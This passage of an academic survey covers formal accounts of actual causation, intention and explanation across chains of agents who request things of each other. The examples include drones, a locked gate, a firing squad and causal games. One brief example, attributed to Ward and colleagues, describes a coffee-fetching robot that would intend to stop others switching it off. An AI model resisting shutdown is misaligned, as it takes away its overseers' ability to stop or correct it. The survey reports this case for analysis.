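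Khan and Soutchanski solve this by checking the effect immediately before the last action in the proposed cause, when the car was not yet hacked, instead of at the end of the scenario. This excludes all the rivals that acted later. They prove that the resulting definition gives exactly the same causes as Batusov and Soutchanski's. They prefer it to Halpern's method of holding certain facts at their actual values, which they consider counter-intuitive because it suspends some of the mechanisms the model is supposed to describe.

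On the original map, neither of the controller's messages to D1 passes the but-for test. Without the warning, the request would have given D1 the intention, and without the request, the warning would already have done so. The warning preempted the request, as Suzy's rock preempted Billy's. The request may still seem to have contributed to D1's intention because it was a backup.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, propose a definition that takes backups into account. They define the cause as the shortest opening stretch of the scenario that meets two conditions. The effect must hold from the end of that stretch onwards, and it must fail to come about if one removes the stretch and keeps only the later actions that are still possible. Suppose a robot picks up block C and then block D, and the effect is that it is holding C or D. Under Batusov and Soutchanski's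 definition, picking up C is the cause. Under Liu and Belle's, the cause is both actions together, because if only the first were removed, the second would still produce the effect.

Liu and Belle admit that this may seem counterintuitive, since picking up C was enough. They point out that Halpern's modified definition also makes each action part of a cause if the model ignores the order of events. They prove that their cause always contains every cause that Batusov and Soutchanski's definition would find, but they don't claim that their account is strictly better.

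Liu and Belle's logic does not yet cover knowledge or intentions. If one extended it to the drone, the cause would be the first three actions: the take-off, the warning and the request. If only the take-off and the warning were removed, the request would create the intention. The request is therefore part of the cause again, but the take-off becomes part of it too, although it had nothing to do with what D1 intended. Liu and Belle acknowledge that their definition can include redundant actions. It would be useful for listing everyone who might have influenced an actor, but less useful for deciding which of them did.

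### When the result of an action is uncertain

So far, each action has had a single predictable result. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) drops that assumption by splitting each action into two parts: the agent's choice of what to do and the environment's reaction, which the agent does not control. An observer may know what the agent did but not how the environment reacted.

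In their example, a robot sends a message from location 0 and then moves to locations 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Locations 1 and 2 are risky, and moving to either of them may or may not leave the robot vulnerable to interference. The observer learns that the robot ended up vulnerable. The actions could have gone in any of three ways:

| Result of moving to location 1 | Result of moving to location 2 | Causes of the vulnerability |
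|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | vulnerable | the move to location 1 |
| vulnerable | no effect | the move to location 1 |
| no effect | vulnerable | the move to location 2 (primary) and the move to location 1 (indirect) |

The move to location 1 is a cause in all three cases, since even in the last one it brought the robot to where it could reach location 2. Khan and colleagues say that such an action *certainly causes* the effect. The move to location 2 is a cause in only one case, so it *possibly causes* the effect. The message and the final move are not causes in any case. The observer already knows that the robot became vulnerable, so cases in which it did not are excluded.

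The number of cases can double with every uncertain action, so checking them one by one is impractical in a long scenario. Khan and colleagues avoid this by working backwards. They show how to turn a question about causes in a scenario of n actions into an equivalent question about the first n − 1, and so on until only the initial situation is left.

They do not apply this to intentions, but it suggests a way to model an actor that may refuse. A request would have two possible reactions, acceptance and refusal. If an actor ended up with an intention that only one request could have given it, that request would certainly have caused it, even if nobody had seen the actor agree.

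This would, however, make the actor's decision a reaction of the environment, like the interference that makes the robot vulnerable. Khan and colleagues leave the environment's choices out of their list of causes because they doubt that it makes sense to hold nature responsible. If acceptance were one of those choices, the causes of the intention would include the requester but not the actor's own decision. A model meant for attributing responsibility would need to represent the decision as an action of the actor.

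### Knowing what caused an intention

An agent may know that something happened without knowing why. In Khan and Lespérance's account, an agent knows that an action caused an effect if the action is a cause in every situation the agent considers possible. Suppose the robot with the block doesn't know whether the block was fragile at the start. After all five actions, it knows that the block is broken. It also knows that the first drop was a cause, because that drop either broke the block or emptied the gripper. It doesn't know whether the second drop was a cause, because the block may already have been broken.

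The robot can find out by making an observation. Suppose it knows that only glass blocks are fragile at the start. If it tests the block's material and learns that it isn't glass, it knows all the causes. More generally, a yes-or-no observation is enough if the causes are the same in every situation that remains possible afterwards. The agent then keeps this knowledge as long as it still knows that the effect holds.

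Agents that can't see the results of their own actions may need several observations to identify a cause. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, in *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), return to the robot that can become vulnerable. This time only one of locations 1 and 2 is risky, and the robot doesn't know which. It knows that it was not vulnerable at the start, but after its journey it doesn't know whether it has become so. It checks and finds that it is vulnerable, so it knows that the move to location 1 was a direct or indirect cause. It then finds out that location 2 is the risky one, so it knows that it became vulnerable on the move to location 2, and that the move to location 1 mattered only because it led there.

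A requester often faces the same kind of uncertainty about an actor. The controller knows that its request caused D1's intention only if the request is a cause in every situation the controller considers possible. If the controller does not know what D1 wanted beforehand, or which routes were open to D1, then in some of those situations D1 already intended to visit the second waypoint. The controller would see D1 comply without knowing whether the request made a difference.

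The controller can infer from its own request that D1 did not already have the requested goal, because agents in these models learn that every action that takes place was possible, and nobody can request a goal that the actor already has. If only separate entries on the list count as goals, the controller still cannot tell whether D1 already intended the visit as a way of reaching its destination. To find out, it would have to learn about D1's other goals and the map.

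These accounts assume that every agent sees which actions take place, even if it does not see all their results. D2 therefore knows that the controller sent D1 a request, and no requester can approach an actor in secret. The accounts also model knowledge, which is always true, rather than belief, so an agent may be unsure what caused an intention but can't be wrong about it. They therefore can't represent a requester who takes credit for a decision the actor had already made, or an actor who sincerely gives the wrong reason for its own intention. Khan and colleagues expect belief to complicate the relation between causes and what agents know about them, and leave belief for later work.

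## Explaining behaviour through a chain of agents

Under the definition used so far, the controller's request does not explain why the drone visited the second waypoint. It caused the drone's intention to go there, but not the visit itself. The flight put the drone at the waypoint, and the take-off made the flight possible. The request did neither, because a drone in this model can fly to a place without intending to go there.

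Rostamigiv and Khan therefore define explanation more broadly than causation, so that it can include the request.

### The recursive definition

An action *a* explains an outcome φ in a scenario *s* if either of these holds:

- *a* is a cause of φ in *s*, or
- some other action *a′* explains φ, and *a* caused the intention behind *a′*.

In symbols, let agent(a′) be the agent who performs a′, Rec(a′, s) the intention behind a′, and s′ the part of the scenario before a′:

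Explains(a, φ, s) if and only if

- Causes(a, φ, s), or
- for some a′, Explains(a′, φ, s) and Causes(a, Int(agent(a′), Rec(a′, s)), s′)

The definition is recursive because "explains" also appears on the right-hand side. Once an action is part of the explanation, one can look for the cause of the intention behind it, and so on. The scenario stops just before a′ because the relevant intention is the one the agent had when it acted. Only actions count as explanations, and intentions link them.

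The drone's flight explains the visit because the flight caused it. Rostamigiv and Khan assume that the intention behind the flight was to visit the second waypoint. If the request caused that intention, as it does on a map with a third route, the request also explains the visit. The next step would be to find what caused the intention behind the request, but the chain ends there because Rostamigiv and Khan give the controller no goals and nobody asks it for anything.

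A longer chain works the same way. Suppose the owner of a yard asks her manager to see that the gate gets locked, the manager asks a worker to do it, and the worker does. The outcome to explain is that the gate is locked.

| Step | Action that explains the outcome | Why it counts | Intention behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker locks the gate | It caused the outcome | The worker's, that the gate be locked |
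| 2 | The manager's request to the worker | It caused the worker's intention | The manager's, that the gate be locked |
| 3 | The owner's request to the manager | It caused the manager's intention | The owner's, that the gate be locked |

Nothing in the scenario caused the owner's intention, so there is no fourth step.

Agents' intentions can explain an outcome that none of them intended. Suppose the locked gate traps a courier in the yard. The worker's action caused that too, so both requests explain it through the same steps, even though nobody wanted to trap anyone. This kind of explanation doesn't settle whether responsibility also passes along the chain.

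### The intention behind an action

The definition requires a way to identify the intention behind each action. Rostamigiv and Khan leave this to a goal-recognition module, which they treat as a black box. The explanation depends heavily on the module's output. If the output were that the drone flew to the second waypoint in order to reach its destination, the explanation would no longer include the request, because the drone had that intention from the start.

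The model specifies everything an agent intends, but not which intention led to which action. Suppose the worker has a grudge against a driver and intends to keep him out of the yard, which he could do in several ways. The manager then asks him to lock the gate, and he does. Locking the gate serves both his intention to keep the driver out and his intention to do what the manager asked, but only the second can be traced back to the manager.

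Donald Davidson used cases like this to argue that reasons are causes (the argument is set out in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). For Davidson, a reason for an action combines a favourable attitude towards a kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without that being the reason why they did it. Davidson saw no real alternative to saying that the reason why they acted is the one that caused the action. If he is right, the module should report whichever intention caused the worker to lock the gate. Rostamigiv and Khan's model cannot be used to check the answer, because it allows intentions as effects but only actions as causes.

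Davidson realized that causation alone isn't enough either. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. The same could happen with a request, for example if a manager shouts at a worker to drop a crate. The worker decides to obey, but the shout has startled him so badly that the crate slips before he can act. A module that only matched actions to intentions would wrongly report that he dropped it to obey the manager.

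In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. According to Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, she thought that an answer giving a reason makes sense of the action from the agent's point of view and does not name a cause. She contrasted reasons with mental causes, such as something seen or heard, which people mention when asked what produced an action. Requests are hard to classify this way. Anscombe herself gave "I put it down because he told me to" as a case where the distinction is not sharp.

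Rostamigiv and Khan's definition is compatible with either view of the link between intention and action, because the module, not the definition, specifies that link. But the definition requires the link between request and intention to be causal. Anscombe would have objected to this if it meant treating the intention as something separate from the action.

She also thought that one action can have several intentions in a definite order. If the man at the pump wanted to poison the household, he would move his arm to pump water, pump water to fill the cistern, and fill the cistern to poison the people inside. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each answer to "Why?" is often a further description of the same action. This matters when people delegate. The manager spoke to the worker to get him to lock the gate, and he wanted that in order to have the gate locked. The owner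 asked only for a locked gate, and the manager could have locked it himself, so her request did not cause his intention to get the worker to do it. If the module reported only that intention, the chain would stop at the manager. The module should therefore report every intention the action served, so that one can trace each of them.

This is risky when nobody can inspect the agent. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) warns that explaining such agents can become an exercise in anthropomorphism, in which people assume the agent wanted whatever a human would have wanted. Guessing is unnecessary for programs with explicit goals and plans. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, explains an action from a time-stamped record of what the program did. If the action was part of a plan the program adopted to achieve a goal, the explanation includes that goal, the beliefs that made the plan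 applicable, and any preference for it over other plans. When asked why a cleaning robot picked up a piece of garbage, their prototype lists five goals, much like Anscombe's series of answers.

Such a record lets us answer Davidson's question about the worker, because it shows which goal started the plan. It does not yet show how one agent's actions are linked to another's. Winikoff and colleagues add messages that let one agent ask another why it did something, so an investigator could question the worker's program and then the manager's. But sending a message is the action that connects one agent to the next, and they leave a full treatment of it to future work.

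### When the request made no difference to the outcome

The definition allows chains of explanation of any length. Causation would work this way if it were transitive, meaning that whenever C causes D and D causes E, C causes E. David Lewis built transitivity into his theory, but most philosophers now reject it as a general rule. Beckers and Vennekens survey the counterexamples in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*. In one, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be absurd to say the boulder caused the hiker to survive. In another, an engineer switches a train to the left-hand track, which rejoins the right-hand track further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise.

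A request can play the part of the switch. Suppose there is no storm, and the controller asks the drone to go by the second waypoint instead of the first. Let R stand for the request, V1 and V2 for visits to the two waypoints, and A for arrival at the destination:

- V2 = R
- V1 = ¬R
- A = V1 ∨ V2

The controller makes the request, so R = 1, V2 = 1, V1 = 0 and A = 1. Each link in the chain passes the but-for test. The drone would not visit the second waypoint without the request, and it would not arrive without that visit, because if V2 is changed to 0 while R stays at 1, it visits neither waypoint. But the request is not a but-for cause of the arrival, because if R is changed to 0, the drone goes via the first waypoint and still arrives.

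Under Rostamigiv and Khan's definition, the request nevertheless explains the arrival. The flight to the second waypoint made the last leg possible, so it is an indirect cause of the arrival, and the request caused the intention behind that flight. The definition does not separate the question of how the drone reached its destination from the question of why it arrived rather than failing to arrive. The request answers only the first, though one could still defend the result by saying that an explanation need not be a cause.

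Beckers and Vennekens propose that if C caused D and D caused E, we can conclude that C caused E as long as C's absence would not have contributed to E. They use "contributed" in a weak sense. A fact contributes directly to an effect if it is a necessary part of some set of actual facts that is sufficient for the effect, and it can also contribute through a series of such steps. The drone example does not meet the condition because, without the request, the drone would have taken the first route, which also leads to the destination. The owner's request does meet it, because her silence would not have helped to lock the gate.

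If a security firm locked the gate every evening unless the owner had given her own instructions, the gate would have been locked even without them. Many people would still say that she had the gate locked, since the firm in fact did nothing. This looks like preemption, with the firm as the backup.

Beckers and Vennekens discuss the same difficulty using a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. If the model includes the trainee's bullet as an intermediate step, its equations have the same form as those for the train, but people say the trainee is a cause and the engineer is not. Beckers and Vennekens think this is because people doubt the backup, since the supervisor might miss or lose her own nerve, in which case the death depended on the trainee. If the backup were certain to succeed, Beckers and Vennekens would accept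 that the trainee did not cause the death.

Under Halpern's modified definition, however, the drone's request is a cause of its arrival in the equations above, because V1 can be held at its actual value of 0. Halpern and Pearl defend a similar conclusion about the train, but only if we take seriously the possibility that the other track would have failed.

Reporting what would have happened without the request is more useful for an explanation than settling which definition is right. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues simulate alternative events to explain what agents do. If a simulation without the request showed the drone still arriving, but via the first waypoint, the explanation could attribute the route to the controller but not the arrival.

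### Where the chain ends

The recursion must end because a scenario contains only finitely many actions and each use of the second condition moves back in time, from an action to whatever caused the intention behind it. Each branch ends at an intention that nothing in the scenario caused, such as the owner's.

This stopping point depends on where the record begins. If it began a day earlier, it might include a letter from an insurer asking the owner to keep the gate locked, and the chain would continue to the insurer. The chain can also branch, so an explanation drawn from a long record could include far more than anyone wants to know. For example, if the worker could lock the gate only because a clerk had given him the key, the clerk's action is an indirect cause, and the explanation also includes anyone who asked the clerk to hand out keys.

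Anscombe identified another kind of stopping point. We can ask a man what he wants something for until he says what is desirable about it. After that, she argued, it makes no sense to ask "What for?" again, though we can still criticize his reasoning. This ends the questions about his own aims, but we can still look for other agents who influenced them. The worker might say that he locked the gate to keep his job, which tells us why he obeyed but not who gave the order.

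The question being asked can also determine where the chain ends. People often ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, and the answer is called a contrastive explanation. Rostamigiv and Khan ask why the drone visited the second waypoint rather than taking its usual path, but their definition doesn't include the alternative. Winikoff and colleagues' method takes the alternative into account by leaving out any factor that would have supported it equally well.

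The same filter applies to the gate. If the question is why the worker locked the gate rather than leaving it open, both requests belong in the answer. If the question is why the worker, rather than the manager, locked it, the owner's request does not belong, because it would have been just as good a reason for the manager to lock it. The chain then stops at the manager's decision to delegate.

The answer also depends on what the questioner already believes. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, give the example of a floor that got wet because it rained and there was a hole in the roof. Mary tells Bob, who knows about the hole, that it rained. She tells Tom, who knows about the rain, that there is a hole. Under their definition, a statement explains a fact to someone if accepting it would make that person believe the fact and leave their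 beliefs consistent. This works for Bob and Tom, because Mary thinks they believe the floor is dry. It works less well for someone standing at the locked gate, who already believes that it is locked, because almost any statement consistent with their beliefs would count as an explanation.

*Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, by Dennis and Oren, describes a method better suited to that person. Two participants, who may disagree about the beliefs, plans and events behind an action, gradually reveal their versions to each other until they find where they differ. If the person at the gate thought the owner wanted it left open, the conversation could stop at the owner's request to the manager.

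The questioner's purpose should determine how much of the chain to report, but not which links the chain contains. Otherwise a manager who had misunderstood the owner could say that he was following her instructions and not mention the misunderstanding. An investigator who has worked out the whole chain from the record can still give a short answer, and others can check what it leaves out.

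## Intention and instruction in structural causal models

Rostamigiv and Khan do not specify how to build the module their explanations need to identify the intention behind each action. Structural causal models suggest one way. We can test whether an agent intended an outcome by asking whether it would have acted differently if that outcome had been certain anyway. For example, a worker who locks a gate only because he wants it locked would not go to lock it if it were about to lock itself.

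This test handles side effects better than the rule that an agent intends whatever is true on all its remaining paths. The man at the pump would still pump for his pay even if someone else were certain to poison the household, so he does not intend the poisoning. The dentist's patient would still want her teeth fixed even if she were going to be in pain either way, so she does not intend the pain. The drone cannot intend the storm, because nothing it does affects the storm.

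### What the agent would have chosen

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn the test into a definition for agents that weigh probabilities. The agent assigns a probability to every combination of causal model and context that it considers possible, and a number, its utility, to each complete outcome. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing action a if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

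- If O′ were certain to take the values that a would give it, some alternative action a′ would be at least as good as a.
- No smaller part of O′ has this property.

In symbols, with EU for expected utility, the first condition is EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ ← its values under a).

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and going to jail at −200, and he is indifferent to whether Sibella dies. Suppose he puts the chance of jail at one in ten. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Louis would do nothing. If instead Sibella were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he would plant the bomb. He therefore intends to affect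 whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

The larger set O′ accounts for agents with more than one motive. Suppose Louis values each death at 50. If only Rufus or only Sibella were certain to die, doing nothing would be worth 50, which is less than 80. Testing the deaths one at a time would therefore imply that Louis intended neither. If both were certain to die, doing nothing would be worth 100, so the smallest set that removes his motive contains both deaths, and he intends to affect both.

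An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular outcome only if it is the best outcome the agent thinks the action could produce.

The modeller can also choose which alternatives to compare the action with. Suppose the manager asks the worker to secure the gate with a chain, and the worker would otherwise have used the bolt. If we compare the request with leaving the gate open, the manager intends the gate to be locked, but if we compare it with using the bolt, the manager intends only whatever the chain adds.

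### Intentionally causing an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition but object to the rule about the best outcome. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility when the user watches. The user watches any video that is addictive or to their taste. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm even more utility, but the algorithm cannot cause this. Since the user falling asleep is the best possible outcome for the algorithm, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule implies that the algorithm intends it, and does not intend the ordinary watching that it chose its videos to produce.

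Ward and colleagues solve this by attaching intentions to outcomes in particular contexts. Their agent follows a policy, which specifies what it does for each thing it might observe. The test for an intention is to guarantee certain outcomes in certain contexts and check whether some other policy becomes at least as good as the agent's own. If it does, and all of those outcomes and contexts are needed for that result, the agent intentionally causes those outcomes in those contexts. When the user falls asleep, the app keeps running no matter what the algorithm recommended. Guaranteeing this changes nothing, so those contexts can be left out. The contexts in which the recommendation made the user watch have to stay in.

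In a simpler example of theirs, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, Bob would not light the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Their proof compares the agent's policy with the other policy that would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed. If the other policy led to the same outcome in a context where the agent intentionally causes it, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, and that context could have been left out of the guarantee. The other policy must therefore lead to a different outcome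 in that context, so the agent's decision passes the but-for test.

The converse is false, since Bob's fire caused the loss of the car. The restriction to the agent's own model also matters. In another example that both papers discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death, but not intentionally, because in his model the pedestrian was somebody else. An agent can also wrongly believe that his action causes an outcome. A manager may believe that the worker will leave the gate open unless asked to lock it, when the worker has already decided to lock it. In the manager's model, his request causes the gate to be locked, and he intends this. The logics based on knowledge could not represent such a mistake.

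The proof shows that the outcome depends on the decision by the plain but-for test, which is more than the theorem requires. This has an awkward consequence for the firing squad. Suppose both riflemen want the prisoner dead, fire for that reason, and hit. The prisoner would have died whatever rifleman 1 did, and the same is true of rifleman 2. By Ward and colleagues' definition, then, neither intentionally caused the death in that context, and Stewart's soldiers could claim that they didn't intend it as well as that they didn't really make a difference.

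Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does better here because it covers all the contexts the agent thinks possible together. A rifleman who thinks the other might miss has a reason to fire, and under this definition he intends the death. But if he is certain that the other will hit, the death gives him no reason to fire, so he doesn't intend it under this definition either. Under Halpern's definition of a cause, the two shots together are a cause of the death and each shot is part of that cause, so each rifleman is still connected to the death. Neither definition of intention combines the two men's choices in this way.

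### Making the intention an effect

Both definitions derive intention from the whole model, including the agent's probabilities and utilities, and do not make it a variable in the model. Only endogenous variables can be causes or effects, so one cannot yet ask whether an instruction caused an intention.

The simplest remedy is to add a variable for the goal. Let R be 1 if the manager asks the worker to lock the gate. Suppose a locked gate gives the worker a utility of 10 if the manager has asked and 0 otherwise, and walking to the gate reduces his utility by 1. If the manager asks, the worker gets 9 from locking the gate and 0 from staying put, so he locks it. He would stay put and get 10 if the gate were certain to lock itself, so he intends the gate to be locked. If the manager does not ask, locking the gate gives him −1, so he stays put and has no such intention. The modeller can therefore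 add an endogenous variable G, which is 1 if the worker has the intention, and set G = R. The request is then a but-for cause of the intention.

Working out G from the worker's utilities also shows what an instruction made him intend. For example, a captain orders a single rifleman to shoot a prisoner and will shoot the rifleman if he disobeys. The rifleman values his own death at −100 and the prisoner's at −10, so firing is worth −10, refusing is worth −100, and he fires. If the prisoner were certain to die anyway, refusing would be worth −110, and he would still fire. He therefore intends only to stay alive, not to kill the prisoner. The captain's order caused the shot and the death, but it did not cause the rifleman to intend the death.

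Now suppose the captain will shoot the rifleman if the prisoner survives, whether or not the rifleman fires. If the prisoner were certain to die anyway, the rifleman could refuse without putting himself in more danger. The prisoner's death is now his means of staying alive, so he intends it. Whether an order creates an intention to kill can therefore depend on whether the captain punishes disobedience or failure. A rifleman who cares only about obeying would resemble the man in the first version, since he would fire even at a prisoner who was about to die anyway. Many people would think it too lenient to say that neither of these two men intends the death. They may still have intended to fire, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending an action from intending an outcome. An agent intends an action if it had at least one alternative and none was better. For someone with a gun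 to his head, they add, the answer depends on whether the modeller counts refusal as an option.

An instruction can also cause intentions that the requester never mentioned. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get the beans, work the machine and keep others from switching it off before it finishes. Each step passes their test for intention, because the robot would skip any step whose outcome was guaranteed without its action. Whoever asked for the coffee has therefore caused the robot to intend to resist being switched off.

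A second way to extend the model is to add a variable for the agent's whole decision rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) does this in *causal games*, which are causal models with several decision-makers, each with its own utility. Every decision has an extra parent whose value is the rule the agent follows, such as "fire if the captain orders it". Every other variable has an extra parent that sets its probabilities. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that agents choose their rules in light of these probabilities and each other's rules, so the graph has arrows into each decision rule from the other rules and from the parents that set the probabilities.

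A goal variable helps explain why a rifleman intended to fire at that moment, while the added rule variable helps explain why he was disposed to obey. The captain's order triggers the rifleman's rule "fire if the captain orders it" but does not change it. The captain's own rule for punishing disobedience could change the rifleman's rule, because it gives him a reason to adopt the rule of obeying.

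However, the graph of decision rules can contain loops, because each agent's best rule may depend on the other's. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) works through a standard case in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Both going to the opera is one solution, because each is responding sensibly to the other. Both going to the football is another, and in a third, each chooses at random with certain probabilities. Halpern's definition requires a context to have exactly one solution, so it cannot determine which of them got the other to go to the opera. The examples that follow use a goal variable and have no loops.

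### Requests that coincide or come too late

With the intention in the model, the definitions of actual cause apply to requests as they do to rocks and rifles. Let A stand for the worker's action and L for the locked gate:

- G = R
- A = G
- L = A

When one manager makes one request, that request is a but-for cause of the intention, the action and the locked gate, so it is a cause under both the 2005 and the modified definitions. The variants below change only what determines G. Since A and L always take the same value as G, each verdict about the intention also holds for the locked gate.

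Suppose the owner (R1) and the manager (R2) ask at the same moment, and either request would be enough, so G = R1 ∨ R2. This case has the same structure as the firing squad, so each request is a cause under the 2005 version. Under the modified version, the pair is the cause and each request is part of it. If the worker would act only when both asked, so that G = R1 ∧ R2, each request would pass the but-for test and be a cause by itself.

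Now suppose that the owner asks at nine and the manager at ten, when the worker has already made up his mind. The equation G = R1 ∨ R2 ignores the order of events, so it gives the late request the same status as the early one. To separate them, the modeller can add variables for which request took effect, like the variables for which rock hit the bottle:

- T1 = R1
- T2 = R2 ∧ ¬T1
- G = T1 ∨ T2

Changing R1 to 0 while holding T2 at its actual value of 0 leaves the worker with no intention, so the owner's request is a cause. The manager's request is not part of a cause under either version, for the same reason that Billy's throw is not.

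But the modeller could also record the timing by having one variable for the intention at nine and another for the intention at ten:

- G9 = R1
- G10 = G9 ∨ R2

The owner's request is the only cause of the intention at nine. The worker would still have had the intention at ten if only one of the two people had kept quiet, so the requests jointly cause it, as they would if made at the same time. All these models give the same result for what the worker would have intended by ten if the owner, the manager or both had said nothing. They give different causes because they contain different intermediate facts that can be held fixed. An investigator therefore cannot choose between them just by asking what would have happened without each request, and would also need to know how the worker took the manager's request, for example whether he ignored it because he had already decided.

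### An actor who would have acted anyway

The worker might have meant to lock the gate even without being asked, because of his grudge against the driver. Let K be 1 if he has the grudge, and suppose that either the grudge or a request would be enough, so G = R ∨ K. If K is an endogenous variable, the request is part of a cause under the modified version, together with the grudge. Under the 2005 version, the request is a cause by itself, because that version allows K to be set to 0. If the grudge is instead part of the context, G is 1 whatever the manager does, and the request is not a cause under either version.

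The same choice affects the earlier conclusion about the firing squad, that the captain's order is not even part of a cause of the death if both riflemen would have fired anyway. This is correct if the riflemen's hatred of the prisoner is part of the context. But if the model has an endogenous variable for each man's hatred, the order is part of a cause, together with the two hatreds.

Timing also affects what counts as a cause. Suppose the grudge would not have moved the worker to lock the gate until his round at six, but at five the manager asks him to lock it. If the model includes variables for which of the two took effect, the request is a cause of the intention under both versions, and the grudge is not.

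| Case | 2005 version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| One request | cause | cause |
| Two requests at once, either enough | each is a cause | each is part of a cause |
| Late request, no variable for timing | cause | part of a cause |
| Late request, variables for which took effect | not a cause | not part of a cause |
| Late request, effect is the intention at ten | cause | part of a cause |
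| Actor already disposed, disposition endogenous | cause | part of a cause |
| Actor already disposed, disposition in the context | not a cause | not part of a cause |
| Request takes effect before the disposition would have | cause | cause |

The two versions always agree here on whether a request has some causal connection to the intention. The choice of variables matters more, and it should depend on the purpose of the inquiry. The worker's grudge is part of the background if we want to know what the manager's request did to this particular worker, but the manager and the grudge both need to be variables if we want to know how much each contributed.

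The choice of variables can change what an actor intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. The lever sends the trolley round a loop, where it hits a man whose body stops it. The person who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who cannot even imagine the man surviving the hit. Whether someone who ordered the lever pulled caused an intention to kill would then depend on how the person pulling it pictured the result.

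A requester may also be ready to act but never need to. In an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison him. If Jones does not, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Jones poisons Smith without prompting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the poisoning is a cause of the death because, if we hold fixed the fact that Black persuaded nobody, Smith would have lived had Jones not poisoned him. Black caused neither the death nor Jones's intention, although he had made sure that Jones would kill Smith one way or another.

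### Agents who change how they respond to orders

So far the worker's response to requests has been fixed. *Dynamics of Causal Dependencies in Multi-agent Settings* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) lets agents change how they respond. Each agent has a function that gives its decision for every combination of values of the other variables, and the agent can rewrite that function. In one example, a bank loan officer's decision on a mortgage may depend on her manager's decision.

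An ordinary intervention in a causal model can only replace a variable's function with a constant. The loan officer could then decide to reject every application, but she could not stop listening to one manager and start listening to another. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore allow an agent to change its response to one combination of inputs while keeping its other responses the same. By making enough of these changes, the agent can adopt any function.

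In a more detailed example, agents 1 and 2 can each order agent 3 to do something, and a variable P determines whose order has priority. Agent 3 at first follows whichever order has priority. It can also decide to trust only agent 2, or to double-check a risky order by waiting unless both agents have given it. Suppose that both give the risky order, agent 1 has priority, and agent 3 carries it out. Halpern's modified definition then gives these results:

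| How agent 3 decides | Agent 1's order | Agent 2's order |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the order with priority, P in the context | cause | not part of a cause |
| Follows the order with priority, P endogenous | cause | part of a cause |
| Trusts only agent 2 | not part of a cause | cause |
| Double-checks | cause | cause |

Every row has the same events, two orders and one action. When P is endogenous, agent 2's order becomes part of a cause together with P, because agent 3 would not have acted if agent 2 had had priority and had given no order. This seems to give agent 2 too much credit, since agent 3 disregarded its order. The unneeded antidote became part of a cause of the coffee drinker's survival in a similar way.

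This framework can represent an actor who stops trusting a requester, which the goal logic's extremely cooperative agents could not do. But it represents the change of trust as a move from one causal model to another, and the definition of actual cause applies within a single model, so the framework cannot identify what caused agent 3 to stop trusting agent 1. The agents also have no utilities, so their functions show how they respond to orders but not what goals they have. Gladyshev and colleagues leave open which changes an agent should be able to make, and note that some would create loops.

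### Causes as strategies

In Gladyshev and colleagues' work, each state of the game is an entire causal model. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) instead turns a causal model into a *causal concurrent game structure*, a tree of possible moves in which each agent chooses the value of its own variable. An agent moves after the agents whose variables its own depends on, so a requester moves before the actor who responds.

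The example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. An obstacle is ahead and the driver is distracted. The detector signals, the assistant brakes, and the car avoids a collision. The driver and the detector move first, then the assistant. Each has two options, so the tree has thirteen states. Both the signal and the braking are but-for causes of avoiding the collision.

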